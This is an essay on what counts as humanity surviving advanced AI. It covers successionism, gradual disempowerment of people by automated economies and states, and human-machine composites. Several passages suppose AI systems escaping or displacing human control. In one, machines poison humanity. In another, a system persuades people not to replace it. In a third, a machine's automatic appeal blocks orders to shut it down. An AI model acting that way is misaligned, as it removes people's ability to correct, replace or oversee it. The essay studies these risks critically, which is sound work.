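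People in Silicon Valley have disagreed about this for years. Astral Codex Ten quotes a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to digital life. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us. Musk's wording suggests that our importance lies in what we start, but he didn't say that we should then disappear.

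### Is this pro-extinctionism?

Torres argues that anyone who wants posthumans to take over favours the extinction of humanity, if "humanity" means our species. Many in Silicon Valley reject the idea of autonomous AIs displacing us but want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) considers this another kind of pro-extinctionism, since *Homo sapiens* would disappear either way.

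Some of these people say that ordinary humans could live alongside the posthumans. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it totally implausible, because powerful posthumans would have no use for us and would want our resources. This prediction about their motives could be wrong, since people spend money on nature reserves and on relatives who will never pay them back. But Shiller's third premise gives it some support, because a posthuman might offer that premise as the reason for not keeping many of us.

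The label "pro-extinctionist" is less helpful when people disagree about what we are. A woman who hopes to survive as an upload doesn't think she is recommending anyone's extinction. She may be wrong about uploading, but she and Torres disagree about what has to survive. Alexander raises a more practical problem for her. He doubts that people will merge with AI by default, since we have never merged with swords, cars or laptops. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone for about ten years, but then the humans stopped adding anything. If he is right, an ordinary AI could succeed us even if people plan to become the successor themselves.

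Other critics try to explain why the idea appeals to AI developers. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who build a technology they believe may be catastrophic feel a painful conflict, and that seeing themselves as heroes on the right side of history helps. This may well be true of some developers, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken, any more than our interest in staying alive shows that Williams was. Not everyone who expects machines to take over welcomes it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a developer at a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but he found it much better than everyone dying.

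### The charge of built-in transhumanism

Influential definitions of existential risk may favour counting machine successors as humanity. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the most influential ones come from a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. The paper objects that Bostrom's definition is concerned only with intelligent life from Earth and what it might become, not with humans as such.

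Cremer and Kemp's best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's fuller account treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. This future would therefore be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect few people would agree. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men, as a sign of how narrow a group transhumanists are.

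The charge fits Bostrom better than Ord or Greaves. A person can count machines as humanity without thinking we should create any, and Greaves's extinction-based definition doesn't require technological progress. Cremer and Kemp anticipate part of this defence. They say leaving "value" and "potential" undefined can hide a commitment to techno-utopian values, and they point to the attention Ord gives to transhumanist expansion into space. They would rather study extinction risk separately from the question of which futures are good.

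They also acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true. A definition limited to *Homo sapiens* isn't neutral either, because it treats the loss of our species as the end even if conscious successors are flourishing. It does have a practical advantage, because we can ask existing humans what they want but can't ask the successors, and Cremer and Kemp place a high value on asking.

### How the heirs came to be alone

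On the successor view, humanity clearly survives through the heirs, who come from us, are conscious and intelligent, do science, make art and live well. If they also respond to moral reasons, they satisfy Ord's clause and Greaves and MacAskill's tests. In Torres's terms, *Homo sapiens* has gone terminally extinct, provided nobody brings it back, but not finally extinct. Whether this is also a normative extinction depends on what we think is essential. Finneron-Burns would say that human bodies are essential, while Shiller would say that the heirs may have everything that made us valuable and fewer of our faults.

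The description of the heirs leaves out how the humans disappeared, which mattered to Sauchelli's verdict on a world of surviving AIs. In one version, people had smaller and smaller families over five hundred years, and the last of them died in old age with machine friends at the bedside. In another, the machines poisoned everyone in an afternoon, regretted it, and became better beings afterwards. The heirs' lives today are the same in both versions, so if succession is defined only by who exists now, humanity survived even the poisoning.

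Its defenders can accept this and still call the poisoning the worst crime in history, much as a country can survive a civil war in which one side murders the other. But they can't use a low probability of "human extinction" to reassure anyone who wants to know whether their grandchildren will be killed.

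## Survival of human control over the future

Suppose the machines kill nobody. People alive today and their grandchildren live long lives, but at some point people stop having any say in where civilization is going. Some writers think humanity would be lost in this future too, because they count humanity as surviving only while people can still control their future.

Guardianship is a small-scale version of the worry. A court that finds an old man unable to manage his affairs can appoint a guardian, who then decides where he lives and how to spend his money. A kind guardian may keep him warmer and better fed than before, but he can't sell his house or dismiss the guardian. Many people would rather be less comfortable and keep control of their own affairs.

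Anyone who holds this view has to say how much control people must lose before humanity is gone. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes of powerful AI. Extinction ends human life, and near-extinction drastically reduces the population for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The paper counts the first three outcomes as failures of humanity to survive, but not a loss of control alone.

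This distinction is hard to apply, because "their own destiny" could mean each person's career and marriage or the kind of society they all live in. The paper invites readers to substitute their own terms. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues call the choice of definition "conceptual engineering", meaning that some definitions of existential risk are more useful than others but none is uniquely correct. Those who think humanity ends when people no longer control its direction can therefore use the same framework and broaden the definition to include the loss of political control.

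### How people could lose control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without any machine rebelling. The paper starts from the reasons large institutions serve people at all. One is that people make choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. Another is that institutions need people, which gives people leverage even where they have few formal rights.

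A mine owner who doesn't care about his miners still has to pay them enough to come to work, and he needs customers who can afford coal. If machines can dig, keep the accounts and manage the firm more cheaply, he no longer needs the miners, and if most of his customers are other machine-run firms, he doesn't need the public either.

A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and any of them can stop cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and 20% from machine-run firms. A national strike would soon force it to negotiate. If the shares change to 5% and 95%, the same strike would be a minor nuisance. Citizens can still vote, but the government has much less to fear from ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

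Culture depends on people too, because songs, beliefs and customs last only if somebody passes them on. A belief that quickly killed everyone who held it wouldn't spread far. Once machines write most of what people read and many people use them as companions, ideas can spread because they suit the machines or the firms that run them, whether or not those ideas are good for people.

Losses in one of these areas weaken people's position in the others. A firm that has replaced its staff with machines can spend the savings on lobbying for lower taxes and looser rules. The state then has less money for schools and less reason to fund them. People who learn about politics from persuasive machines find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong, so they are less able to organize against the firm. Everyone may be acting sensibly, since a manager who refuses to automate will lose business to one who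 does.

Kulveit and colleagues say that this disempowerment would be "global and permanent", and that it could plausibly lead to human extinction because people need substantial resources to flourish. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Alignment, which means making each AI system do what its designers intend, would not be enough, since a perfectly obedient system would still help its owner do without staff. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, calls this the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they still have to keep their influence in a world that runs better without them. The commentary adds that "gradual" might mean only a few years.

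### Collapse or smooth running

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also argues that an AI catastrophe need not be sudden, but the slow path she describes has a different outcome. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the risk is of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

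Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people can't tell real news from fabricated news. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and attempts to restore order fail because people no longer trust their governments or each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI application in the story could have ended civilization.

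Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever rebuild.

Kasirzadeh's path ends with the power off, whereas on the path Kulveit and colleagues describe, the power could stay on and the trains could run better every year. Kasirzadeh wants a network of monitoring bodies to watch for the point at which accumulated disruptions become dangerous, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system. Such a network might catch an approaching collapse, but people could lose control while everything it measured improved, so it would also have to measure who can still change what.

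The speed of a catastrophe doesn't determine what people lose in it. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

### The argument and its premises

The case for treating a loss of control as the end of humanity can be put like this:

1. People have some control over their future now.
2. They have it largely because economies, states and cultures need them.
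3. Machines will remove most of this need.
4. Without it, votes, property and protest won't keep control in human hands.
5. People won't be able to regain control.
6. If people have lost control for good, humanity has not survived.

The first five are claims about history or predictions, and someone could accept them all and still reject the sixth.

### Has humanity ever steered?

Nobody decided that there should be an industrial revolution, or that farming should replace hunting. Humanity has no common government, and most of what it has done to the planet was a side effect of people pursuing other things. If humanity has never controlled its future, it can't lose that control to machines.

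People have occasionally shaped the future on a global scale. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover. But most human control is local. Towns decide where to build, unions negotiate hours and countries change their constitutions. Even though no one directs humanity as a whole, it would be a serious loss if people everywhere could no longer make these decisions.

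This reply makes the first premise more plausible, but it also means that there is less to lose than "control over the future" suggests. It helps explain why humanity was already present fifty thousand years ago, when there was no civilization for people to influence. A band of hunters could choose where to camp and whom to follow, and no greater power could permanently overrule them.

Control also has to belong to enough people. If a dozen owners commanded all the machines, and the machines obeyed them perfectly, some humans would be in control, but the other eight billion would be in much the same position as the dependent population. If control by any human were enough, a permanent world dictatorship would count as humanity's survival. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely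 than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Even if that guess is right, the risk that most people lose control is higher than the risk of gradual disempowerment, because a small group could take control from them first.

We can't say exactly how many people have to share control for humanity to count as surviving. Few people had any say in government for most of recorded history, and we still count humanity as having survived then. But people without a say could hope to win one, and many of their descendants did. A dictatorship defended by machines might remove that hope.

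### Does control depend on being needed?

Many people are treated well although nobody needs their labour. Governments pay pensions to the very old, and hospitals care for patients who will never work. Norway has grown rich from oil since the 1970s and remained a democracy, although its government could fund much of its spending from oil. So institutions can outlast the need for people's labour that helped create them, at least if they were strong to begin with. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, police its streets and work on its rigs, and no country has yet tried to remain democratic while needing almost nobody's labour.

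People have some say in whether machines will remove the need for them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for treating technology as the main driver of events and people as "relatively static onlookers". The feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse. He thinks real societies would notice what was happening, argue about it and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. Writers in the United States have already gone on strike for limits on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

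Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt but, as Jedlička reports, assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. He thinks they give conflict too little attention, which seems fair, since an uprising could change policy long before such forces existed. But resistance to automation has a poor record. Textile workers who fought it lost, and in their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently stopping automation in a whole field. Their best counterexample is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

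Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments. The European Union might protect workers while the United States presses ahead, so disempowerment would not be global. A single region where people still governed themselves would refute a claim that humanity as a whole had lost control. But such a region might fall so far behind economically and militarily that it kept its independence only while its neighbours allowed it.

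### Votes, property and protest

People who are no longer needed may still own things. In a comment on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since the profits should go to people if they own the machines. The reader also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed the starving instead of building gold statues in honour of AI.

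Shares have value only as long as courts enforce ownership, and votes matter only as long as officials act on the result. Both depend on institutions that people may no longer influence. Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, compares some common responses to a shell game because they keep moving the hard part of the problem out of sight. For example, someone might say that the state will keep the economy serving people, that voters will keep the state honest, and that a free press will keep voters informed, without noticing that the press is part of the economy. A reader of the post replied that people are often short-sighted but sometimes think ahead and act against their immediate incentives.

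Aligned AI might help people keep control of the future. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, people could ask it which policies would leave them powerless and avoid those policies. Skeptics reply that many AI systems would be loyal to companies and governments, which serve people less reliably than they appear to.

Even a loyal adviser might present a firm with unwelcome choices. It could honestly report that it can build a more capable successor with a 90% chance of also being loyal. A firm that refuses may lose to competitors who accept. If the firm accepts ten such offers in a row, and the chances are independent, the probability that every successor is loyal is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Agreements between competitors could remove the pressure to accept. People have made such agreements before, so the fourth premise is far from certain, but they would have to make these while they still had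 the influence to enforce them.

### Getting control back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether people could simply deal with these problems as they emerge. They often can with other technologies. For example, cities that built motorways through their centres later tore some of them down.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI becomes harder to remove the more widely people use it throughout the economy, so each year of deployment brings possible points of no return closer. This creates a problem for cautious governments that want to ban any step with too high a risk of very serious harm. If each year of development adds one percentage point to the risk and the highest acceptable risk is five points, no single year's increase exceeds the limit, but the total does in the sixth year. They think an ideally cautious government would take into account that choosing to continue one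 year makes it more likely to continue the next, and would stop at the limit. They accept that real governments will struggle to tell when they have reached it.

None of this shows that a loss of control would last forever. Machines might break down, come into conflict with each other or give power back. But the loss could still count as permanent if people had no realistic way to end it themselves. The old man under guardianship doesn't regain control of his affairs just because his guardian might someday give it back.

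### A guardian who governs better

Losing control may not be a disaster, even if every prediction in the argument is right. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It suggests that aligned AI could do better on every count, and that refusing to let it make decisions could be "a grave mistake". A well-meaning machine government might prevent wars that a human one would start, and parents whose children would have died in those wars may not care whether humans or machines prevented them.

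The same piece argues that handing over decisions can increase people's effective control, and this is often true. A passenger who chooses to go to Lisbon is more likely to get there if she lets a pilot fly the plane than if she insists on flying it herself. But if the pilot decides that she would be happier in Oslo and takes her there, she hasn't controlled where she went, even if he is right about her happiness. The case for delegation therefore supports machines that pursue goals people can set and change, but not a guardian that sets the goals for them.

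A reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* shows how limited a guardian's protection might be. In its analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them, while other humans care only about their own growth and security. The monkeys' welfare depends on how much influence their representatives keep in the city. If the representatives start to lose influence, the monkeys can do nothing to help them and may not know it is happening.

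Someone who is confident that the guardian will stay kind and powerful won't find this very worrying, and could say that humanity survives under the guardian because its members flourish. A supporter of the control view could equally say that humanity has ended, even though the people are doing very well. Whether humanity survives and whether people live well are separate questions, so giving up control may have been worth it if the guardian has prevented a nuclear war.

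### Giving up control freely

Another defence of machine rule appeals to human agency. Suppose that after years of debate, nearly everyone on Earth votes to give machines permanent authority. Overruling the vote would also take control away from people, perhaps over the most important decision humanity ever makes for itself.

Choosing to hand control of the future to machines would be an exercise of human agency, but exercising a power doesn't mean keeping it. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill thought the law shouldn't enforce the contract, because the reason for letting the man make his own decisions was the value of his freedom, which the contract would end. Someone could disagree with Mill about enforcement and still accept that the man is no longer free after the sale.

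The handover also binds people who never voted on it. A child born a century later would inherit a government that her great-great-grandparents chose and that she can't remove. Every generation binds the next to some extent, since nobody chooses the country of their birth and voters leave behind debts, borders and nuclear waste, but most laws leave later voters a way out. Germany's constitution puts a few principles beyond amendment, but its last article provides for its replacement by a constitution the German people freely adopt. A handover with a similar clause would be much easier to defend, provided the clause still worked when somebody tried to use it.

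People may never vote on whether to give up control. If they hand over their institutions one popular step at a time, they consent to every step without ever considering whether to accept the result. Their consent to each step therefore doesn't show that they chose to give up control. Even if they did make that choice, once and well informed, it would not mean that they still had control.

### Veto, revision and replacement

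To decide whether people still have control, we need to know what to look for. In a system where people and machines make decisions together, people need three powers:

- Veto: they can stop a particular decision.
- Revision: they can change the goals that the system pursues.
- Replacement: they can remove the system and put another one, or themselves, in its place.

Each power has to work in practice, including when the system would do better by its own standards if people didn't use it.

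In a hypothetical benefits office, a machine decides claims. Officials review 10,000 of its decisions a year and overturn 200. Every overturned decision goes to an automatic appeal, which restores 190 of the machine's original answers. The officials have changed only 10 of the 10,000 outcomes, or 0.1%, so their control over the decisions seems to be nominal.

But suppose that the legislature wrote the rules applied on appeal, can change them, and can scrap the whole system. Suppose also that it employs enough trained clerks to decide claims by hand until it finds a better system. The officials may change so little because the machine applies the legislature's rules more accurately than they do. If so, the 190 restored decisions corrected human mistakes. People have kept their agency in this office, although their power to veto single cases is weak.

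In another office the figures are identical, but the clerks retired long ago and nobody understands the files. Any order to change the rules or shut the machine down goes to the same automatic appeal. People in this office have lost their agency, and would have lost it even if the appeal had let all 200 decisions stand, because they would be changing 2% of outcomes with no way to end the arrangement.

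The power to replace a system comes in degrees, which we can partly measure. If a machine decides all 10,000 claims an office receives each year, and a clerk can decide 500, the office needs 20 clerks to manage without the machine. If it had only two, they could decide 1,000 claims, and 9,000 families would be left waiting. The legislature might still have a legal right to switch the machine off, but few politicians would dare to use it. A government that wanted to keep this power could hold regular drills without the machine, as hospitals do with their backup generators.

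Drills wouldn't reveal whether people's wishes were still their own. A system that chose what everybody read might persuade them not to want to replace it, and could then leave them the power to do so without risk of being replaced. This would be hard to distinguish from ordinary satisfaction with a system that works. Hearing criticism of the system from sources it didn't control would help.

Doing most of the work is also different from being in control. For example, an AI model might write 80% of a software company's code and run a quarter of the company's research projects under human supervision (these numbers are again invented).

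Neither figure measures how much control the company's staff have. An architect controls the design of a house without laying any bricks. If the staff can reject the model's code, change what it works on and go back to doing the work without it, they have all three powers, however much code it writes. Staff at a company where AI wrote only 5% of the code might have less control, if that 5% determined who could access everything else and nobody knew how to remove it.

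Human control can still weaken over time as machines do more of the work. Reviewers who see thousands of changes a day may start approving them without understanding them, and engineers who no longer write code may forget how. The 80% figure doesn't show whether people could still take over, but it is a reason to check.

### An unused switch and a fenced reserve

The dependent population has none of the three powers over the course of its civilization. Its members may choose their own jobs, spouses and hobbies, but they have no say in what the machines do. If they have no realistic way of changing this, they are permanently disempowered, and on the control view humanity has not survived. Cappelen and colleagues would probably say that humanity has lost control but still survived, as long as people's personal choices are meaningful.

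Under the control view, a small change to the case reverses the conclusion. Suppose that the machines would hand back power whenever a majority of people asked, that people could manage if they did, and that nobody has wanted to ask in a thousand years. Daily life is the same as before, yet humanity now counts as surviving because people could take back power. A power can matter even if nobody uses it. A wife who could leave her husband but never wants to is in a very different position from one whose husband has locked the door, even if both are happy at home. The difference would become obvious if the husbands, or the machines, began to behave badly.

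The ten thousand people in the reserve also have no influence over the civilization around them. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as near-extinction, whoever was in charge, because the fall in population is drastic and lasting. On the control view, the size of the population matters less than what its members can decide. If the machines choose the people's food and mates, as a zoo does for its animals, the people have even less control than the dependent population. If the machines only guard the fence, the people inside might run their own farms, schools and courts, and could have more control over how they live than billions of comfortable people elsewhere.

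North Sentinel Island is already something like a self-governing reserve. India forbids outsiders to approach it, and its inhabitants have driven visitors away with arrows and, as far as anyone can tell, run their own affairs. They have no say in Indian politics, but nobody concludes that they have died out as a people. By that standard, humanity could survive in a self-governing reserve. Someone who thinks humanity's survival requires influence over the course of civilization would disagree, and could point to how little protects the reserve. If the machines decided to take the land, the residents could vote against moving but could not prevent it.

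## When humans are parts of a larger human-machine system

People and machines already do most things together, but asking which of them controls the future treats them as two parties, one of which will prevail. Perhaps the system they form is what has to survive, rather than the people or the machines. Humanity would then last as long as the system does, whatever happened to its parts.

Hardly anyone defends this view explicitly, but several writers have described such a system, and we can work out from their descriptions what the view implies.

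### Clover, bees and machines

Samuel Butler published an article called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, and later built part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) on it. In the novel, the people of an imaginary country destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years after reading a scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which argues that machines are evolving and will overtake humans.

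The scholar argues that machines have a reproductive system even though they need people to help them reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. People also depend on machines. He thinks they would die out in about six weeks if they lost every tool, including their knives and clothes, and forgot how to make more. He points to how many people spend their lives tending engines, and wonders whether man will become "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". He expects the machines to treat people kindly, because the machines will need people.

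A second scholar answers that machines are only limbs that people keep outside their bodies, so a spade lengthens the forearm of the man digging with it. Both scholars accept that people and machines can't do without each other, but they disagree about whether people own the system or are kept for its use, like livestock.

### Technology that leaves the network

In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden distinguished two senses of "human", which he developed in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). In the narrow sense, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*. The "Wide Human" is the worldwide network of people together with their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. Anything that depends on this network to keep working and contributes something in return is part of it, including toothbrushes and cows.

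Roden draws the boundary so widely because technology helped to make people what they are. Once some populations kept dairy herds, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genes for it spread. Similarly, people can multiply six-digit numbers because they learn numerals and a routine that somebody else invented.

Roden defines a descendant of the Wide Human as posthuman once technical change allows it to function and multiply outside the network. He calls this going "feral". Anything that descends from it is also posthuman. A robot would have gone feral if it could find its own power, repair itself and build more robots with no help from people or their factories. It wouldn't have to be clever or conscious. Roden wrote in 2013 that no artificial intelligence could do this, and data centres still need people to build, repair and power them.

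If human survival means the survival of the Wide Human, many changes no longer threaten humanity. The implanted population can replace all their tissue and still belong, as long as they and their devices need each other. The danger begins when some technology can leave the network. Roden doesn't call this a catastrophe, because he thinks we can't tell whether posthumans would be good or bad until some exist. Leaving also does no harm by itself. Robots that settled on an asteroid wouldn't affect the network, but if they became independent and stayed to compete for its land and power, they might destroy it.

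Technology can leave the network while staying in the same place. If the machines that look after the dependent population no longer need anything from people, they have gone feral by Roden's test, even though they still supply people with food. The network has then split, and the people are in the part that can't produce its own food.

*The King of Weird Futures*, a sceptical review of *Posthuman Life*, asks why leaving the network should produce anything stranger than change inside it would. This objection isn't decisive against Roden's definition, since he is defining where the boundary lies, not how different things are on either side. It is more serious for anyone who wants to use the boundary to identify catastrophes. Roden mentions the Borg, a powerful collective in *Star Trek* whose members can no longer reflect or act for themselves. If something like the Borg developed on Earth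 and kept trading with everybody else, it would never have left the Wide Human, so the test would not identify it as a catastrophe.

### When selection acts on wholes

Roden's test is about parts that can leave. The biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, is interested in how parts lose the ability to. Several times in the history of life, things that used to reproduce separately have become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. Single cells became the cells of animals, and solitary insects became workers in a hive. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality. It happens roughly like this:

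1. Parts live in groups, and the groups differ from one another.
2. Something makes the groups multiply as groups, with each new group resembling the one it came from.
3. Groups that do better leave more copies. A trait that helps the group can now spread even if it costs the part that has it.
4. Once parts multiply only through the group, being able to live alone no longer helps them. They can lose this ability without leaving fewer descendants, and may leave more if the loss helps the group.
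5. Eventually the parts can't live apart, and the group holds together without outside help.

Natural selection can't explain the second step, because groups have to multiply as groups before selection can act on them. Rainey proposes "ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings at first make groups multiply. He illustrates it with an experiment on two kinds of bacteria that differ only in whether they glow red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, started two new wells from each with about 100 cells per new well, and discarded the other 30. In a comparison group, they randomly chose which 30 wells to keep.

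After 35 rounds, every well in the comparison group was green, because green cells grow faster. The wells selected for colour still contained both kinds. Selection on the wholes had overridden one part's advantage over the other. The bacteria hadn't become dependent on each other in those 70 days, so the experiment supports only the early steps. For the later steps, Rainey relies on mathematical models, in which the two kinds evolve ways of keeping their proportions steady after the outside selection stops.

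He thinks a simple law could provide the scaffolding for people and AI by requiring everyone to own an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new one for each child. A device that influences whom its owner marries and how healthy she stays can affect how many children she has. The person and the device would then reproduce as a pair, and selection would act on pairs.

To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose that in 1% of pairs the person leaves nearly every decision to the device, that these pairs have 10% more children than the rest, and that children always take after their parents. The deferential pairs would outnumber the others after 49 generations, or roughly 1,400 years, even if they were no happier.

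Rainey describes some human transitions as "imminently realizable". The law may be achievable soon, but its effects are not. Inheritance might also be too weak, because manufacturers keep updating the software on phones, so a child's phone may resemble other new phones more than it resembles her mother's. Rainey also worries about such interference, particularly from governments and from political or religious groups that want to influence what each generation passes on.

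Companies could change much faster than families. Rainey points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that businesses vary and compete but don't usually have offspring. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in one AI system, someone could copy the system to another city, where it would recruit new people, and the new firm would resemble its parent. If every firm made its copies once a year, firms with the same 10% advantage would become the majority in about 50 years.

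### Did the ancestors of mitochondria survive?

Almost every cell in the human body contains mitochondria, small structures that supply most of its energy. They descend from bacteria that lived on their own until, well over a billion years ago, one of them ended up inside another microbe and stayed there. It could now multiply only if its host did. Over time most of its genes disappeared or moved into the host's nucleus. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, compared with thousands in many free-living bacteria, and they can't live outside a cell.

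The ancestors of mitochondria survived by the standard of descent, since an unbroken line connects them to the mitochondria in our cells. They also did very well in numbers, since each of us carries quadrillions of their descendants. But no mitochondrion can find its own food or divide independently, as those ancestors did. If only free-living organisms count, this branch died out, although related bacteria that never merged with another cell still live in soil and seawater.

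By the standard of descent, people would also survive as parts of composites, because those parts would still be our descendants, and there might be far more of them than there are of us. But the merger seems harmless for bacteria because they had no plans it could frustrate and, presumably, no experiences it could spoil, whereas people have both. Mitochondria are therefore good evidence that a population can grow enormously while losing its independence, but they aren't evidence about whether we should mind losing ours.

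The partners in the ancient merger ended up unequal. The host's line gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which Rainey calls an "energetic workhorse". He warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, "essential but subordinate", and that having invented AI would not protect them. Even an essential partner may later become dispensable. In 2016 biologists described a microbe from a chinchilla's gut that has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them. It had acquired another way to do the one job it still needed them for.

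### Linked brains

We can still count the people in a system made of people and devices. Counting becomes harder if the system connects their brains. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss joining two brains the way the corpus callosum joins the two halves of a single brain. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, each half seems to have its own mind. Sotala and Valpola expect linking two brains to do the reverse and produce one mind with the memories of both.

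They estimate that this would take at least millions of connections. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, whereas one of the implants they cite had 96 electrodes. They think a likelier route is an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would learn over months or years to work with its owner's brain and could then connect to other people's. In principle, it might allow several streams of conscious thought to share a set of memories.

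Suppose Albert and Bob merge into a mind that Sotala and Valpola call Albob. He remembers both childhoods and may well feel that he is both men. Some psychological accounts of identity agree that he is. On others, one person cannot be the continuation of two, so Albert and Bob have both ceased to exist and Albob is a new person. It is unclear whether Albob has to honour Bob's contracts, or whether forcing Bob to merge would be murder.

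The same uncertainty affects any attempt to measure human survival by counting people. If eight billion people merged in pairs, and the resulting minds kept merging in pairs, one mind would remain after 33 rounds. The population count would fall from eight billion to one, which would look like near-extinction, but on the more generous view of identity everyone would have survived as that one mind.

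People might merge their minds for good reasons. An economist linked to a physicist could notice connections between their subjects that neither would have known to look for. But they might also merge because those who refuse can't find work. Sotala and Valpola think the pressure would be greatest among uploads, since an employer could make thousands of copies of whichever one worked best. If minds that didn't care about staying separate were more productive, they could soon outnumber the rest, and separate persons might disappear without anyone having decided that they should.

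### What chickens got out of it

More than twenty billion chickens are alive at any time, several times the number of people. They owe their numbers to a partnership with humans, and as domestic animals they belong to Roden's Wide Human. A chicken bred for meat typically lives for about six weeks in a crowded shed, and may grow so fast that its legs fail. The partnership has greatly benefited the poultry industry and spread chicken genes widely, but it is hard to see how it has benefited the chickens themselves.

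A system can last and grow while its members lose their welfare, their choices or their existence as separate beings, which is the main reason to doubt that the system is what has to survive. Rainey considers a human society organized like a beehive, in which one line breeds and everyone else works for it. He thinks this is extremely unlikely, but such a society would be very stable, and he says it would be "truly horrific" to people like us.

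A defender could reply that we don't pity the cells in a healthy body. People have long compared society to a body. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe proposals that society may come to dominate people as an organism dominates its cells. *Human societal development*, a paper on the same question, notes that the Victorian thinker Herbert Spencer based much of his sociology on the comparison between society and an organism. But Spencer also saw that the comparison breaks down because a society's members are conscious and the whole is not, whereas an animal has a consciousness that its cells presumably lack. He concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members.

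Spencer's point would also apply to a human-machine system, unless the system had a mind of its own. Evolution wouldn't guarantee that it had one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks separately what would make a human-AI composite a single thinker, even if it already evolved as a unit. If the composite felt nothing, its success could be good only for the beings inside it or for others it helped.

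Still, membership can greatly expand what people can do. No violinist can play a symphony alone, and a hermit who depends on nobody has no one to fix his teeth. If part of a person's mind is already in her devices, as Clark and Chalmers argued, then making her independent of them would remove part of her. Similarly, a press release on the science news service idw, about an article by Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg, says that many of life's great evolutionary transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". This is true, but an advantage to the whole isn't always an advantage to the parts, as the chickens show.

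Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how groups of related uploads might evolve to be so loyal that members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, but they could also override human values more effectively than any army of individuals could.

### Three conditions of membership

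To tell a system that enlarges people's lives from one that uses them up, we can ask three things about it:

- Can its members leave?
- Could they live without it?
- Does it do well only if they do well?

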